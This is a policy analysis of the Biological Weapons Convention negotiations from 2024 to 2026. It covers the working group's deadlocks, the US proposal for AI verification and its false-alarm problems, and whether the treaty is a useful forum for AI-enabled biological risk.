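The annual Meeting of States Parties that followed in December 2024 could barely open because none of the three regional groups would nominate a chair. Bulgaria's ambassador took the job only on the day it began. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024) calculates that delegates used about 25 minutes of the 18 hours available. The room and interpreters cost as much as they would have for a full meeting.

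In December 2025 the Working Group tried to finish its whole report in a week. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned delegates that failure would probably delay the recommendations until 2028 at the earliest. They started with a 29-page draft, had almost finished page 9 by Wednesday evening, and were at the top of page 21 when time ran out on Friday. Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie, watching from the back of the room, could not tell whether it cared about the quality of the text or was stalling.

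The Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday. Its *Provisional programme of work* (2025) allowed three days for a general debate, statements by non-governmental organisations, an update from Meyer, the budget and the Implementation Support Unit's annual report. Russia blocked adoption of the agenda, and the meeting lasted one day (The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2026). South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, said the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2025).

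This was the third such failure in a row. Many delegations want the annual meeting to oversee the new mechanisms, including the science body, and take some decisions about them. Russia has shown how easily one country could stop that meeting from doing its job, so a mechanism that needed the meeting's approval might be blocked every December.

Meyer used the empty conference room for informal talks, since the states parties had already paid for it. Belgium pointed out that its experts had gone home. When Meyer suggested that they watch the UN's webcast, Russia refused because the talks were informal.

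The extra session in February 2026 took its five days from the time planned for August. Meyer limited speakers to three minutes on each paragraph, and to two minutes if they spoke again. He lost patience when Russia described the discussion as a "first reading" of a text that delegates had been going through since December. At the end of the session, he said that what remained "may be the most difficult parts" and that most of it required political choices rather than clarification.

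### What 93.5 per cent agreed means

The draft went from half agreed to 93.5 per cent agreed in eight months. But delegates are working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a government that dislikes the last disputed paragraph can still withdraw its support for all the others.

The percentage also measures the amount of agreed text, regardless of how hard it is to agree on. The first three pages of the December 2025 draft mostly recited the mandate, session dates and names of office-holders. Agreeing on them raised the percentage as much as agreeing on three pages about sanctions would have. Cutting a disputed paragraph also raises the percentage, and Meyer has made a good deal of progress this way.

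The August figures also overstate how much delegates achieved that week. On the second day Meyer announced that 90.6 per cent of the text had been formally agreed. The 93.5 per cent calculated after the session includes text agreed only in informal talks, so the formally agreed share rose by at most about three percentage points. Delegates did settle some difficult matters in that time, including the whole section on confidence-building measures and most of the wording on what future verification talks might cover.

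The text still to be agreed affects much of what delegates have already accepted. Before negotiations began in August, Meyer set aside two questions on which governments were far apart: the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. Both questions come up in each mechanism. For example, the paragraph on who will run the science body is mostly agreed, but one of its two gaps concerns consensus.

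The figures still have value because governments have spent months on these compromises, and most would be sorry to lose them. Guthrie also points out that negotiators usually make their final concessions only when time is very short, though other negotiations have failed because they left too much for the last few days.

### What Russia, Iran and the United States object to

Russia says it wants a stronger treaty than the one on offer. In the month it stopped the special conference, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for a legally binding protocol "covering all articles of the Convention with an effective verification mechanism". It claimed the overwhelming majority of states parties agreed. To answer those who say nobody can verify the treaty, it cited two groups of government experts from the 1990s that had found verification measures could be useful. In another statement, Russia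 made the same demand and promised to keep working in the Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Presumably it fears that governments will settle for a science panel and a cooperation fund and never return to the protocol.

Russia has a point that many governments would like binding verification, and China called for a protocol in a November 2025 policy paper. But none of Russia's usual allies publicly backed its move against the special conference. The draft would also set up a working group on compliance and verification, which could consider legally binding measures. By holding up the report, Russia is delaying the most promising route to the binding verification it says it wants. Guthrie finds it odd that countries which once refused other steps because verification was not on the agenda might block progress now that it is.

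Russia also uses the meetings to pursue its accusations about American biological activity in Ukraine. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia presented a working paper on the subject at the December 2023 session, and the United States and Ukraine strongly rebutted it. The United States said Russia had never intended to engage constructively in the formal consultation that states parties held on the charges in 2022. This dispute makes it harder to believe that Russia's objections are purely procedural.

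Iran has been more consistent. It says that delegates should treat all parts of the mandate equally and agree on them at the same time. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, Iran is mainly interested in peaceful cooperation and technology transfer, mainly targets sanctions, and considers only a legally binding agreement sufficient. This position makes sense for a country under heavy sanctions, because accepting the science body first would give up bargaining power for very little in return. But equal treatment cannot mean a new body for each of the seven topics, and nobody has suggested that it should. Iran has also repeatedly proposed amendments that had already failed to win support, which took up other delegates' time.

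A week before the August 2026 session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in various forums and mentioned this treaty by name. CBW Events identifies these two countries as the ones that have raised objections in recent sessions. Its daily accounts suggest that the United States also belongs on that list, since it was alone in its position on several points in 2026.

American policy has changed more than either of the others'. After ending the protocol talks in 2001, the United States avoided discussing verification for two decades. In November 2024, though, it and six other countries submitted a paper covering a possible organisation to implement the treaty and visits to laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Littlewood and Lentzos considered this more concrete than anything else in over 20 years. The United States was also among the 39 countries that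 wanted the special conference.

Since the change of administration in 2025, American delegates have dropped their support for endorsing the Tianjin guidelines for scientists and tried to remove wording on regional and gender balance. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told delegates that "new thinking" was needed on how to strengthen the treaty and give more assurance that countries obey it. In February 2026 American delegates proposed that the planned verification talks deal only with Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. In August they raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

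The proposal on Articles I and II is a reasonable starting point. Some of the countries that opposed it want to verify Article X too, but checking whether a government shares enough technology is very different from looking for weapons. The United States, however, did not make its concerns about donors to the cooperation fund clear on either of the two days the issue came up in August. CBW Events described this as an apparent change of national policy. Other delegations can hardly offer a compromise if they don't know what the concerns are.

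The United States has not tried to stop the whole package, and its objections are narrower than those of Russia and Iran. But because the report needs consensus, any government can block it by maintaining even a minor objection to the end. On the last day of the August session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same proposal. They accepted a revised version that afternoon.

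### The tenth session

Bencini spoke again on 21 August 2026, his last working day in Geneva. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes him as saying he remained optimistic, but that "if we don't find an agreement, the whole process risks imploding". The treaty would then go back to where it stood in 2021, he said, because governments would not repeat the work they had done since. He had an obvious interest in saving a process he helped to create, but he also knew how hard it had been to start. The same governments seem unlikely to agree to another four years of talks straight after a failure.

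The last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making the destructive side of biology more accessible. He urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 Review Conference could act "without delay", according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) adds that he named the lack of a permanent scientific body among the treaty's gaps. As of 7 December, the outcome of the session was unknown, as was that of the Meeting of States Parties due from 14 to 16 December, which has to set the Review Conference's dates.

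If the Working Group adopts its report, the Review Conference will still have to approve the two mechanisms. Under a plan that gained support in February, the science body's chair would draw up a list of committee members for the conference to approve, but the body cannot have a chair until the conference creates it. Delegates would need a special arrangement for choosing the first members, and they would have to start on it well before the conference.

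Strengthening the treaty would also require more money from governments. CBW Events estimated that the first phase would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, and in August 2025 it advised delegations to start warning their finance ministries. Many governments have a policy of no real growth in what they pay to international bodies. Littlewood and Lentzos write that "work may as well end now" if governments say they cannot accept any increase.

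If the Working Group fails, its mandate ends with no recommendations. A government could still take the draft to the Review Conference as its own proposal, but delegates would have a few weeks to resolve disputes they had not resolved in four years, and the same objectors would be there. The BioWeapons Prevention Project finds it hard to see what such a conference could produce, and reports that some delegates are already talking about moving the work to another treaty.

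When the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work, it passed the task to the next year's Meeting of States Parties, which adopted one. Following that precedent would be a weak fallback now, because the annual meeting has completed only formalities for the past three years.

Delegates could also do what they did in 2022 and cut whatever any delegation objects to. That might produce a report by Friday evening, and the outline of the science body would probably stay in. But the sentences most likely to be cut are those on sanctions, trade and funding, which Iran and some other countries expect in return for accepting the rest.

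## The American proposal to use AI to verify the treaty

President Donald Trump proposed using AI to catch violators of the treaty, whereas most of the people who raised AI at the treaty's meetings feared that it would help somebody make a weapon. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

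The announcement surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had ended the last serious negotiations on verification in 2001. It was less of a reversal than it seemed, since the previous administration had co-sponsored a working paper on laboratory visits in November 2024, but such papers get far less attention than a president's speech.

Hardly any detail followed. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who writes the blog The Trench, pointed out that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. He also noted that Trump improvised remarks about nuclear weapons and about AI in general but none about verification, and concluded that the president had no particular system in mind. A speaker's asides are weak evidence of policy, but the lack of a published plan also supports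 this conclusion.

Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Russia could praise it without changing its position, as it has demanded verification for years and blames the United States for the lack of it. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state but said that technology would have to be part of a broader strategy, including better annual returns and a stronger Implementation Support Unit. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) called the proposal a "significant milestone". The article appeared in *National Defense Magazine*, and a research institute that serves the US Department of War publicised it, so its praise is weak evidence for the proposal.

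### The follow-up in Geneva

The US government said nothing further in public for more than two months. Shortly before the December 2025 session, the American mission in Geneva briefed several delegations on the initiative. One person who attended thought it could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no concrete vision behind it.

The United States then held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno was the main speaker, joined by officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy. The first question on UNODA's flyer was "What exactly is AI?", and Zanders found most of the presentations about as basic as that.

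DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries compile their annual returns, flag research that might be a problem, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these uses would help a government carry out the treaty at home or respond to an attack. Only flagging research, and perhaps monitoring supply chains, comes close to checking whether another government is cheating. DiNanno mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI.

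A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked, and maintain confidence in it. Trust was the system's main selling point, but by Zanders's account the speakers sidestepped the questions.

Richard Guthrie was kinder in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), writing that many aspects were unresolved but that DiNanno's presence showed how much political attention the idea was getting. Zanders agrees that such visits are rare, and can remember only three others in 29 years of attending the treaty's meetings: John Bolton in 2001, Ellen Tauscher in 2009 and Hillary Clinton in 2011. All three addressed the official meeting, however, and Zanders wonders why DiNanno spoke at a side event instead.

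The United States probably could not have given a speech in the plenary anyway, because Russia blocked the official meeting that day. But it could still have submitted a written proposal. The meeting's final list of documents included 44 working papers, some of them speeches that governments had been unable to deliver. The United States did not submit a paper explaining its system.

During the 2026 talks on verification, American delegates argued about which articles it should cover and whether it should be legally binding. Guthrie's daily reports from the February and August sessions do not mention the AI system. The United States and Germany held another lunchtime event in August, but its advertised subject was using AI to implement the treaty rather than to verify compliance.

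The clearest American spending on AI and biology that year was $4 million, about twice the treaty's annual budget, to prevent the misuse of AI models that handle chemical and biological molecules. The U.S. Department of State offered the money in a May funding notice, *Safeguards Development for AI-Enabled Chemical and Biological Molecular Models* (2026). It expected to support two to five projects for up to two years each, with results such as software tools, codes of ethics and international workshops. The funding is sensible and addresses the danger that outside experts had been describing to delegates, but it would not show whether any country obeys the treaty.

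### A political opening

Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote less than two weeks before the side event that delegates were paying too much attention to AI. Fluegel accepts that AI will not solve verification, but argues that the United States, which had resisted many plans to strengthen the treaty, was suddenly interested in it, and that delegates should offer the Americans something they wanted before their interest faded.

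They could, for example, ask the United States to supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their annual returns. Trump could present this as a success for American technology, and the recipients would get some of the cooperation that Article X promises. David Stiefel, a former Biden administration biodefence official who now works for NTI, argued in February that the Trump administration's interest may be the key to keeping the treaty alive, according to a summary by Geneva Solutions (2026).

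This is good tactical advice, and delegates could have followed it with little trouble, but later events have weakened the case for it. Fluegel counted Russia's praise as a promising sign, but Russia then blocked the Meeting of States Parties on the day of the American side event. The cooperation mechanism was the obvious place to offer AI tools to poorer countries. In Guthrie's accounts of the 2026 talks on it, however, the Americans mainly object to donations from outside the treaty's membership.

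In December 2025 it was reasonable to say that the details could wait. A year later the US government does not seem to have published any, and Zanders's description of the proposal as thin fits better than Fluegel's description of it as an opening. The two descriptions are compatible, because a president's vague promise can still be useful if other governments turn it into a specific request, but there is little sign that any of them tried.

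### How an AI system might work

Others have published more detail than Washington on how AI verification could work. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, examines what AI could do for the treaty in practice. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a possible procedure in more detail.

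The system would first gather information from the annual returns, known as confidence-building measures. These are hard to compare because they arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text. A language model could extract each facility's type, activities and applicable laws, and put them in one table. The operators would then add public material such as scientific papers, patents, budgets, procurement notices, trade figures and satellite images.

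Next, software would look for anomalies, meaning departures from a facility's usual pattern. A laboratory might suddenly buy equipment suited to highly infectious germs, or a research group that publishes regularly might go quiet. Either could be a sign of secret weapons work, but the laboratory could also have started a vaccine project, and the research group could have lost its grant.

A human analyst would therefore have to check each flag against other sources and drop those with an innocent explanation. If doubts remained, the country concerned would receive a notice with the reasons and have time to reply in writing. The formal consultations that Article V already allows would come only after that. Smith and colleagues and Georgetown Security Studies Review argue that the software should assist people and never deliver a verdict.

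Some of the components are already used elsewhere. A South Korean institute uses AI to initially classify large numbers of nuclear exports, and researchers are exploring machine learning for nuclear safeguards, the checks that stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. However, nuclear inspectors can visit a site when something looks wrong, and nobody can do that under the Biological Weapons Convention.

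Smith and colleagues also report that general chatbots often misclassified products under export controls, even when given the relevant laws and lists, because they lost track of the layered conditions and exceptions. That evidence dates from January 2026 or earlier, and current models may well do better. Still, the chatbots were given the exact rules, whereas software looking for a secret weapons programme would have to work from hints.

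### Annual returns and trials

The annual returns are the best place to start. Since 2020, according to Smith and colleagues, only 60 of the 189 states parties have submitted one every year, and 35 have never submitted one. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of staff and continuity, not to political resistance. In many countries one official must collect information from several ministries, and may have moved to another job by the following year. AI could draft the return from existing records and flag contradictions with the previous one. Smith and colleagues found that nobody was yet using AI for this.

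*BWC confidence building measures*, a study that draws on interviews with 53 experts, reports that hardly anybody analyses the returns and that many people doubt whether they are complete or accurate. AI could help a lot with the analysis. It could do much less about accuracy, because a government with something to hide could use the same software to remove contradictions before submitting its return.

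Using AI to detect violations is a bigger step, and Smith and colleagues describe the idea as still "largely conceptual". After Trump's speech, NTI said it was pursuing a pilot to test ways of finding signs of high-risk or illegal activity, but it did not say what data the pilot would use or when it would finish. NTI has some relevant experience from applying machine learning to nuclear proliferation.

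Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial that would use the annual returns and public data. The organisers would judge it by whether returns became more complete, how many countries took part, how many questions between governments the trial prompted and resolved, and whether users found it fair and not too burdensome. These measures are useful, but a system could do well on all of them and still miss a weapons programme. The trial would need a harder test in which somebody plants evidence of an invented programme in the data without telling the analysts. Cassidy Nelson's proposal to simulate a violation would come closer to such a test.

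### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the system monitors 10,000 biological facilities worldwide and 10 of them are doing illegal weapons work. Suppose also that it detects 90 per cent of the illegal facilities and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal facilities | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate facilities | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
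| All facilities | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about 9 of the 109 flags, or roughly 8 per cent, are correct. The detector in this example is very good, but legitimate facilities outnumber illegal ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate facility in 1,100.

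If none of the 10,000 facilities were breaking the rules, the system would still raise about 100 flags, almost as many as the 109 it would raise if there were 10 secret weapons sites. A headline that AI had found a hundred suspicious laboratories would therefore be almost no evidence that any of them were breaking the rules.

The system could still help analysts. In this example, a flagged facility is about 80 times as likely to be illegal as one picked at random, and a small team can look closely at 109 facilities but not at 10,000. Without inspectors, however, the team can only follow up by reading more documents and then asking the government, which will deny wrongdoing whether or not it is guilty.

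The real figures could be much worse than the assumed ones. Nobody knows how many illegal facilities exist, and developers have few known violations they could use to train software to recognize present-day ones. They could estimate the false alarm rate by running the system on laboratories they trust, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether it catches nine out of ten violators.

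### Accusations between states

If the analysts asked about the flags in confidence, a hundred mistakes would be tolerable, because they would lead to about one unnecessary question for every two states parties. If the flags became public, any government that wanted to accuse a rival could choose from about a hundred innocent laboratories and say that a neutral machine had flagged them.

Governments already make such accusations without AI, as Russia did over American biological work in Ukraine. If an AI system had flagged one of the laboratories in question, Russia's claims would have been harder to dismiss, even though the flag would not have made them true.

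The Washington Times (2025) reported that American intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as a cover for weapons work with marine toxins. Software could easily find Chinese papers on marine toxins, but it could not tell from them whether the research was meant to protect people who eat shellfish or to poison people, and the treaty's ban depends on that purpose. China would also have good reason to ask who had trained the software.

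A system that relied on public data would also probably flag open countries mistakenly more often than secretive ones, because it would have data on most of what open countries do and very little of what secretive ones do. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 of the treaty's 189 members submitted annual returns in the latest count, but 74 of them restricted access, leaving 39 public returns. Governments would then have a reason to publish less, when the treaty needs them to publish more. Access to the restricted returns would help, but the countries that restricted them would have to agree to let software analyse them.

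### Secret data and unexplained results

A flagged country cannot defend itself unless it knows why it was flagged. Some AI models give results that even their developers cannot fully explain. Smith and colleagues say that people must be able to understand and contest any judgement that relies on AI, and that those who supply data must share how they collected and selected it. They warn that without common standards, AI could worsen disagreements between states.

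The best examples of secret weapons work are probably in intelligence files, which no government will publish. If the United States trained a verification system on its files, other countries could not check whether the examples were accurate or had been chosen to make certain rivals look guilty. But if the system were completely open, violators could learn what triggers an alarm and avoid it.

A partial answer is to disclose the evidence for each flag, even if the model stays secret. If the system flags a laboratory because of three unusual purchases, other governments can look up the purchases and ask about them without trusting the software. This would not work for a flag based on hundreds of small signals, so it would be wise to leave such flags out of any formal complaint.

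Somebody could also feed the system false information, to hide a programme or to incriminate a neighbour. Smith and colleagues suggest using distributed ledgers, shared records that reveal any later change, to prove that nobody has altered a return since a government submitted it. That would prevent later tampering, but a government could still submit a false return.

Another question is who would run the system. Georgetown Security Studies Review expects some governments to resist control by a single company or country, such as the United States. The obvious alternative is the Implementation Support Unit, but its four full-time staff are already busy. Many poorer countries lack the computing power and specialists to check the results themselves, so they would have to trust someone else's assessment.

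### The proposed verification group

Any formal discussion of these problems would probably take place in a new working group on compliance and verification, which the 2027 Review Conference would set up. Under the draft, every state party could join. The group would develop measures to build confidence that countries obey the treaty and to detect and deter violations. It would also consider possible methods and techniques, which could include AI. In February 2026 CBW Events reported a clear consensus that the group should exist.

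Delegates have argued mainly about what it should discuss. The draft mentions "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase from 2022 meant to keep every option open. Some delegations argue that verification cannot work unless it is legally binding. Others want a binding core with voluntary measures around it. AI could fit that arrangement quite well, because no country needs permission to analyse public data. A duty to answer questions about the results, or to let inspectors in, would have to be binding to be worth much.

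In August 2026 the Dutch facilitator of the talks proposed wording that follows Article I. The group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, and then equipment and means of delivery. According to a United Nations transcript, the facilitator said the text deliberately avoids prescribing too much of what experts should discuss. Delegates accepted most of the wording, so a government could raise AI under any of these headings without reopening the text.

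During the same session, India asked for any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". The phrase is common in diplomacy, but it would matter a great deal if an AI system had far more data on some countries than on others. A government flagged more often than its neighbours could reasonably quote the phrase in protest.

CBW Events notes that the estimated cost of the group's meetings, about US$600,000 a year, does not include extra staff time. It also leaves out verification itself, because delegates thought it too early to discuss that cost. Governments would have to find separate money to build and run an AI system and to pay analysts to check what it flags. The United States could offer to pay, but the system would look more American as its contribution grew.

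The group cannot meet until the Review Conference creates it, so its first meeting would probably be in 2028. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his administration wants the group to take up the president's idea, it will have about a year to put forward a proposal that other governments can examine.

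## Whether the forum has been a useful channel for AI risk

People who call the Biological Weapons Convention a useful place to raise AI risk, and people who call it a dead end, often mean different things by "useful". Five tests help to separate the meanings:

- attention from officials, so that ambassadors and UN leaders raise AI-enabled biology themselves
- shared understanding, so that delegates from rival blocs have roughly the same accurate picture of what AI can do
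- agreed text that states parties adopt and that clearly covers AI
- a working institution with the job of studying AI for the treaty's members
- changed conduct by governments or AI developers that would not have happened without the meetings

Only changed conduct makes anybody safer. The rest matter because they could lead to it.

### How the record scores

Officials now pay attention to AI. None of the 2022 decisions mentioned it, but by August 2026 the Working Group's chair was giving it as a reason for the group's work. UN Secretary-General Guterres also stressed AI in his message to the group's last session, which Hürriyet Daily News reported. It is harder to say who deserves credit for this attention, because AI was widely in the news during these years, and diplomats who had never attended a lunchtime briefing would still have heard that it might help someone make a weapon.

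Many delegates share some understanding that AI brings both risks and benefits, but it is shallow, and anyone could get it from a newspaper. A more useful understanding would include how a chatbot differs from a protein design model, and which stages of making a weapon still need skilled hands-on work. The experts in the Trieste trial understood these things, but nobody seems to have tested whether delegates do. Asking delegates ten questions before and after a briefing would cost almost nothing, and the organisers would learn more from the answers than from attendance figures.

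The forum has so far failed to produce agreed text on AI risk. The draft report's recommendations do not name AI, and no conference has adopted them. If the Working Group agrees on its report by 11 December, it would be fair to count that as a partial success.

Four years of talks have not created a working institution either. They have produced a detailed design for one, which has some value because a later conference could take it up, but nobody is studying AI on the treaty's behalf today.

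### Conduct outside the meetings

The treaty's clearest effect on conduct predates modern AI. In 1990, 15 years after the treaty entered into force, the United States enacted the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act expressly to implement it. The act makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, so an American who made one with a chatbot's help would be breaking a law that exists because of the treaty.

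The treaty is much harder to connect with recent safeguards on AI. OpenAI had specialists in biological risk test GPT-4 before it released the model on 14 March 2023. The Working Group opened its first session the next day, so the practice can't have come from the group's debates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes chemical and biological risks among those that developers of the most capable models should assess. The White House reportedly directed senior officials in 2026 to examine how to counter AI-enabled biological threats, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*.

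The American debate is also mostly about national law and company practice. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers prevention under four headings: general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA screening together with laboratory regulation. An appendix covers proposed legislation. The US government could act on any of these without going through the convention's meetings in Geneva.

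Whether the treaty's meetings influenced such safeguards is an open question. AI companies have other reasons to adopt them, including legal liability and fear of regulation at home. The same biosecurity specialists advise companies and brief delegates, so both groups can get an idea from them independently. Crediting the meetings would require evidence such as a company policy that cites them or an official's statement that a briefing in Geneva changed a rule, rather than just similar wording or convenient timing.

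The treaty itself has probably helped AI developers indirectly. A developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons doesn't first have to argue that such weapons are illegitimate. That was not obvious in the 1960s, when the United States had a large biological weapons programme. The treaty helped to settle the matter, although nobody can measure how much of today's revulsion comes from it.

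Claims by people who wanted to influence the talks warrant more caution. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists ways non-governmental organisations can help, and argues that explaining science in terms delegations can act on "turns a technical debate into a negotiable one". That is plausible, but the article gives no example of a paragraph that changed as a result. It attributes the August 2026 progress on the science mechanism to a shift towards smaller consultations, many of which were held in private without the outside experts.

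### What the treaty offers

Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, including the United States and China, which lead in AI, and several countries that would be unlikely to meet in a smaller group. This broad membership matters because a disease can cross borders whoever made it, and an agreement without Russia, Iran or Pakistan would leave out governments that others worry about. The treaty also already bans making an AI-designed disease as a weapon, while most proposals for an international agreement on AI would require governments to negotiate what to forbid first. Anyone who proposes a new treaty should have to explain what it would ban that this one does not.

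Sceptics can fairly reply that any of the 189 members could object, and that a ban nobody checks may not stop a government that means to cheat. The German Marshall Fund article calls the Convention "indispensable" but warns that biosecurity is changing faster than anyone can draft laws. The ban is valuable to governments, but that does not make the Convention's meetings a good place to work on AI.

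Developing countries have more say at the treaty's meetings in Geneva than in most discussions of AI. Uganda, for example, has no part in deciding what the leading models will answer, because a few companies in the United States and China make those decisions. At the meetings, it can describe what frequent outbreaks are like and block any text it objects to. A sceptic would reply that this veto matters little because the texts have little effect. Still, officials who take part, such as the Ugandan vice-chair of the Trieste trial, may learn things about AI that they can use at home.

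Supporters also point to a lasting community of informed diplomats, but diplomats are the members who leave soonest. Those who stay are mostly researchers, campaigners and a few officials in capitals. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, for instance, has published reports from the treaty's meetings since 2006. These people can help each new group of delegates by explaining what the previous one agreed, but they cannot vote or negotiate. Experts who want delegates to remember what they hear about AI should probably spend more of their time on officials in capitals, who are likelier to stay in one job.

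The treaty might be most useful in an emergency. If a strange outbreak led one government to accuse another of releasing an AI-designed virus, the two governments could start formal consultations under existing rules, among people who had already met. Creating such a procedure during a crisis would be very hard. But the consultations over Russia's accusations in 2022 did not resolve them, and AI would make the scientific questions harder.

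### Why the forum may be inert

The treaty binds states, but much of the relevant ability now belongs to companies and universities. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that governments drafted such agreements to control state programmes that grew germs in secure facilities for battlefield use. It finds a "profound mismatch" between these agreements and a world where start-ups and contract laboratories can do advanced biology, though it does not treat the treaties as obsolete.

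Supporters can reply that treaties usually reach companies through national law, as the American act of 1990 shows. This works when governments want it to, but they may want to protect their companies instead, as the treaty's history shows. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American explanation for rejecting the draft verification protocol in 2001, which included the risk to "confidential business information". AI developers guard their models and test results at least as closely as drug companies guard their production methods, so a proposal to share either through the treaty would face the same objection.

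Meeting only every five years to make decisions is a serious weakness when those decisions are about particular AI tools, because the tools will have changed before a decision takes effect. It matters much less for the ban on biological weapons, which has needed no amendment since 1972. Governments could use the meetings to agree on broad duties and leave the details to national regulators and scientists.

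The hardest criticism to answer is that a single objection can stop any text. But an objection cannot stop governments from acting together outside the text. Littlewood and Lentzos ask whether states parties need the traditional model, in which everyone accepts the same obligations by consensus, or could opt in only to the mechanisms they agree with.

An opt-in science panel would suit AI quite well. The 39 governments that wanted a special conference in 2024 could pay for the panel and publish its findings for everyone. It would have less authority than a universal panel, since Russia or Iran could dismiss the findings as Western, and poorer countries might see it as a way around the bargain on cooperation. To answer that complaint, the sponsors would have to offer seats and travel money to countries outside the group. Even a weaker panel in 2027 would be better than waiting until 2032 for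 a universal one.

### Lewis's objection

Ten days after the August 2026 session, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, called proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Such proposals had become more common after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria.

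Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement. Leaders must share a fear of the danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. All parties must want to deal with it, and Lewis sees little sign that China or Russia wants a serious discussion with the United States. There must also be few participants, because each new one makes agreement harder, which makes the United Nations the wrong place to begin. Lewis would also keep company leaders from taking part as equals, and warns that non-governmental participants could turn negotiations into "seminars".

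This argument is convincing when applied to a new treaty that limits AI. China might well enter talks mainly to slow American companies, as Lewis suspects, and the United States has lost the habit of making formal agreements with its opponents. But the Working Group is not trying to negotiate one. Its main AI-related proposal is a panel of scientists who would write reports, which requires far less trust. Lewis also writes that managing the risk means asking what should supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. That question is much closer to the Working Group's task than the article's headline claim suggests.

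The Working Group's history partly supports Lewis's argument about the number of countries involved. A smaller forum would remove many minor disputes and could leave out Iran, but it would still need Russia and the United States, which have caused many of the group's difficulties. Lewis's view on China applies better to governments than to experts, since Chinese and American specialists have shared panels and endorsed the same recommendations on AI and biology.

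Lewis is less persuasive on the weapons themselves. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He counts only two uses, in a salad bar and a subway car. This omits Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The claim that the weapons are easy to make also fits poorly with the evidence that novices struggle in the laboratory. The risk to the attacker probably deters most governments, but it would be much less likely to deter a group that did not care about its own survival.

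### What an institution did with the same subject

The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same members as the Biological Weapons Convention and many of the same disputes, but it also has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with several hundred staff, inspectors and a Scientific Advisory Board.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the board's interest to 2012, when it noted the growth of shared chemical databases. The board gave big data and AI a section of its 2018 report and held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In April 2024, the OPCW brought in ten outside AI experts. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risk, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants.

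The board met again in May 2024 and recommended a temporary working group on AI. According to OPCW (2024), the Director-General agreed and announced the decision to member states in July. That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI for 190 people from 46 member states. The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. It heard 26 presentations and met three times in person and every two weeks online. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it, and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai.

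The group published its report in March 2026, with 16 recommendations. Many concern the OPCW's own work, such as using AI to process the declarations that countries submit, with people checking the results. Others also involve companies and governments. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and to warn those companies of the risks. It also proposes giving national authorities a list of signs of misuse, which might include unusual query patterns or purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Countries with advanced AI could "twin" with countries that have less, to share training and technical help.

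The chemical board's study took about 22 months from recommendation to report, longer than the proposed biological body would need in theory. The chemical board's advantage is that it already exists and the Director-General can start a study.

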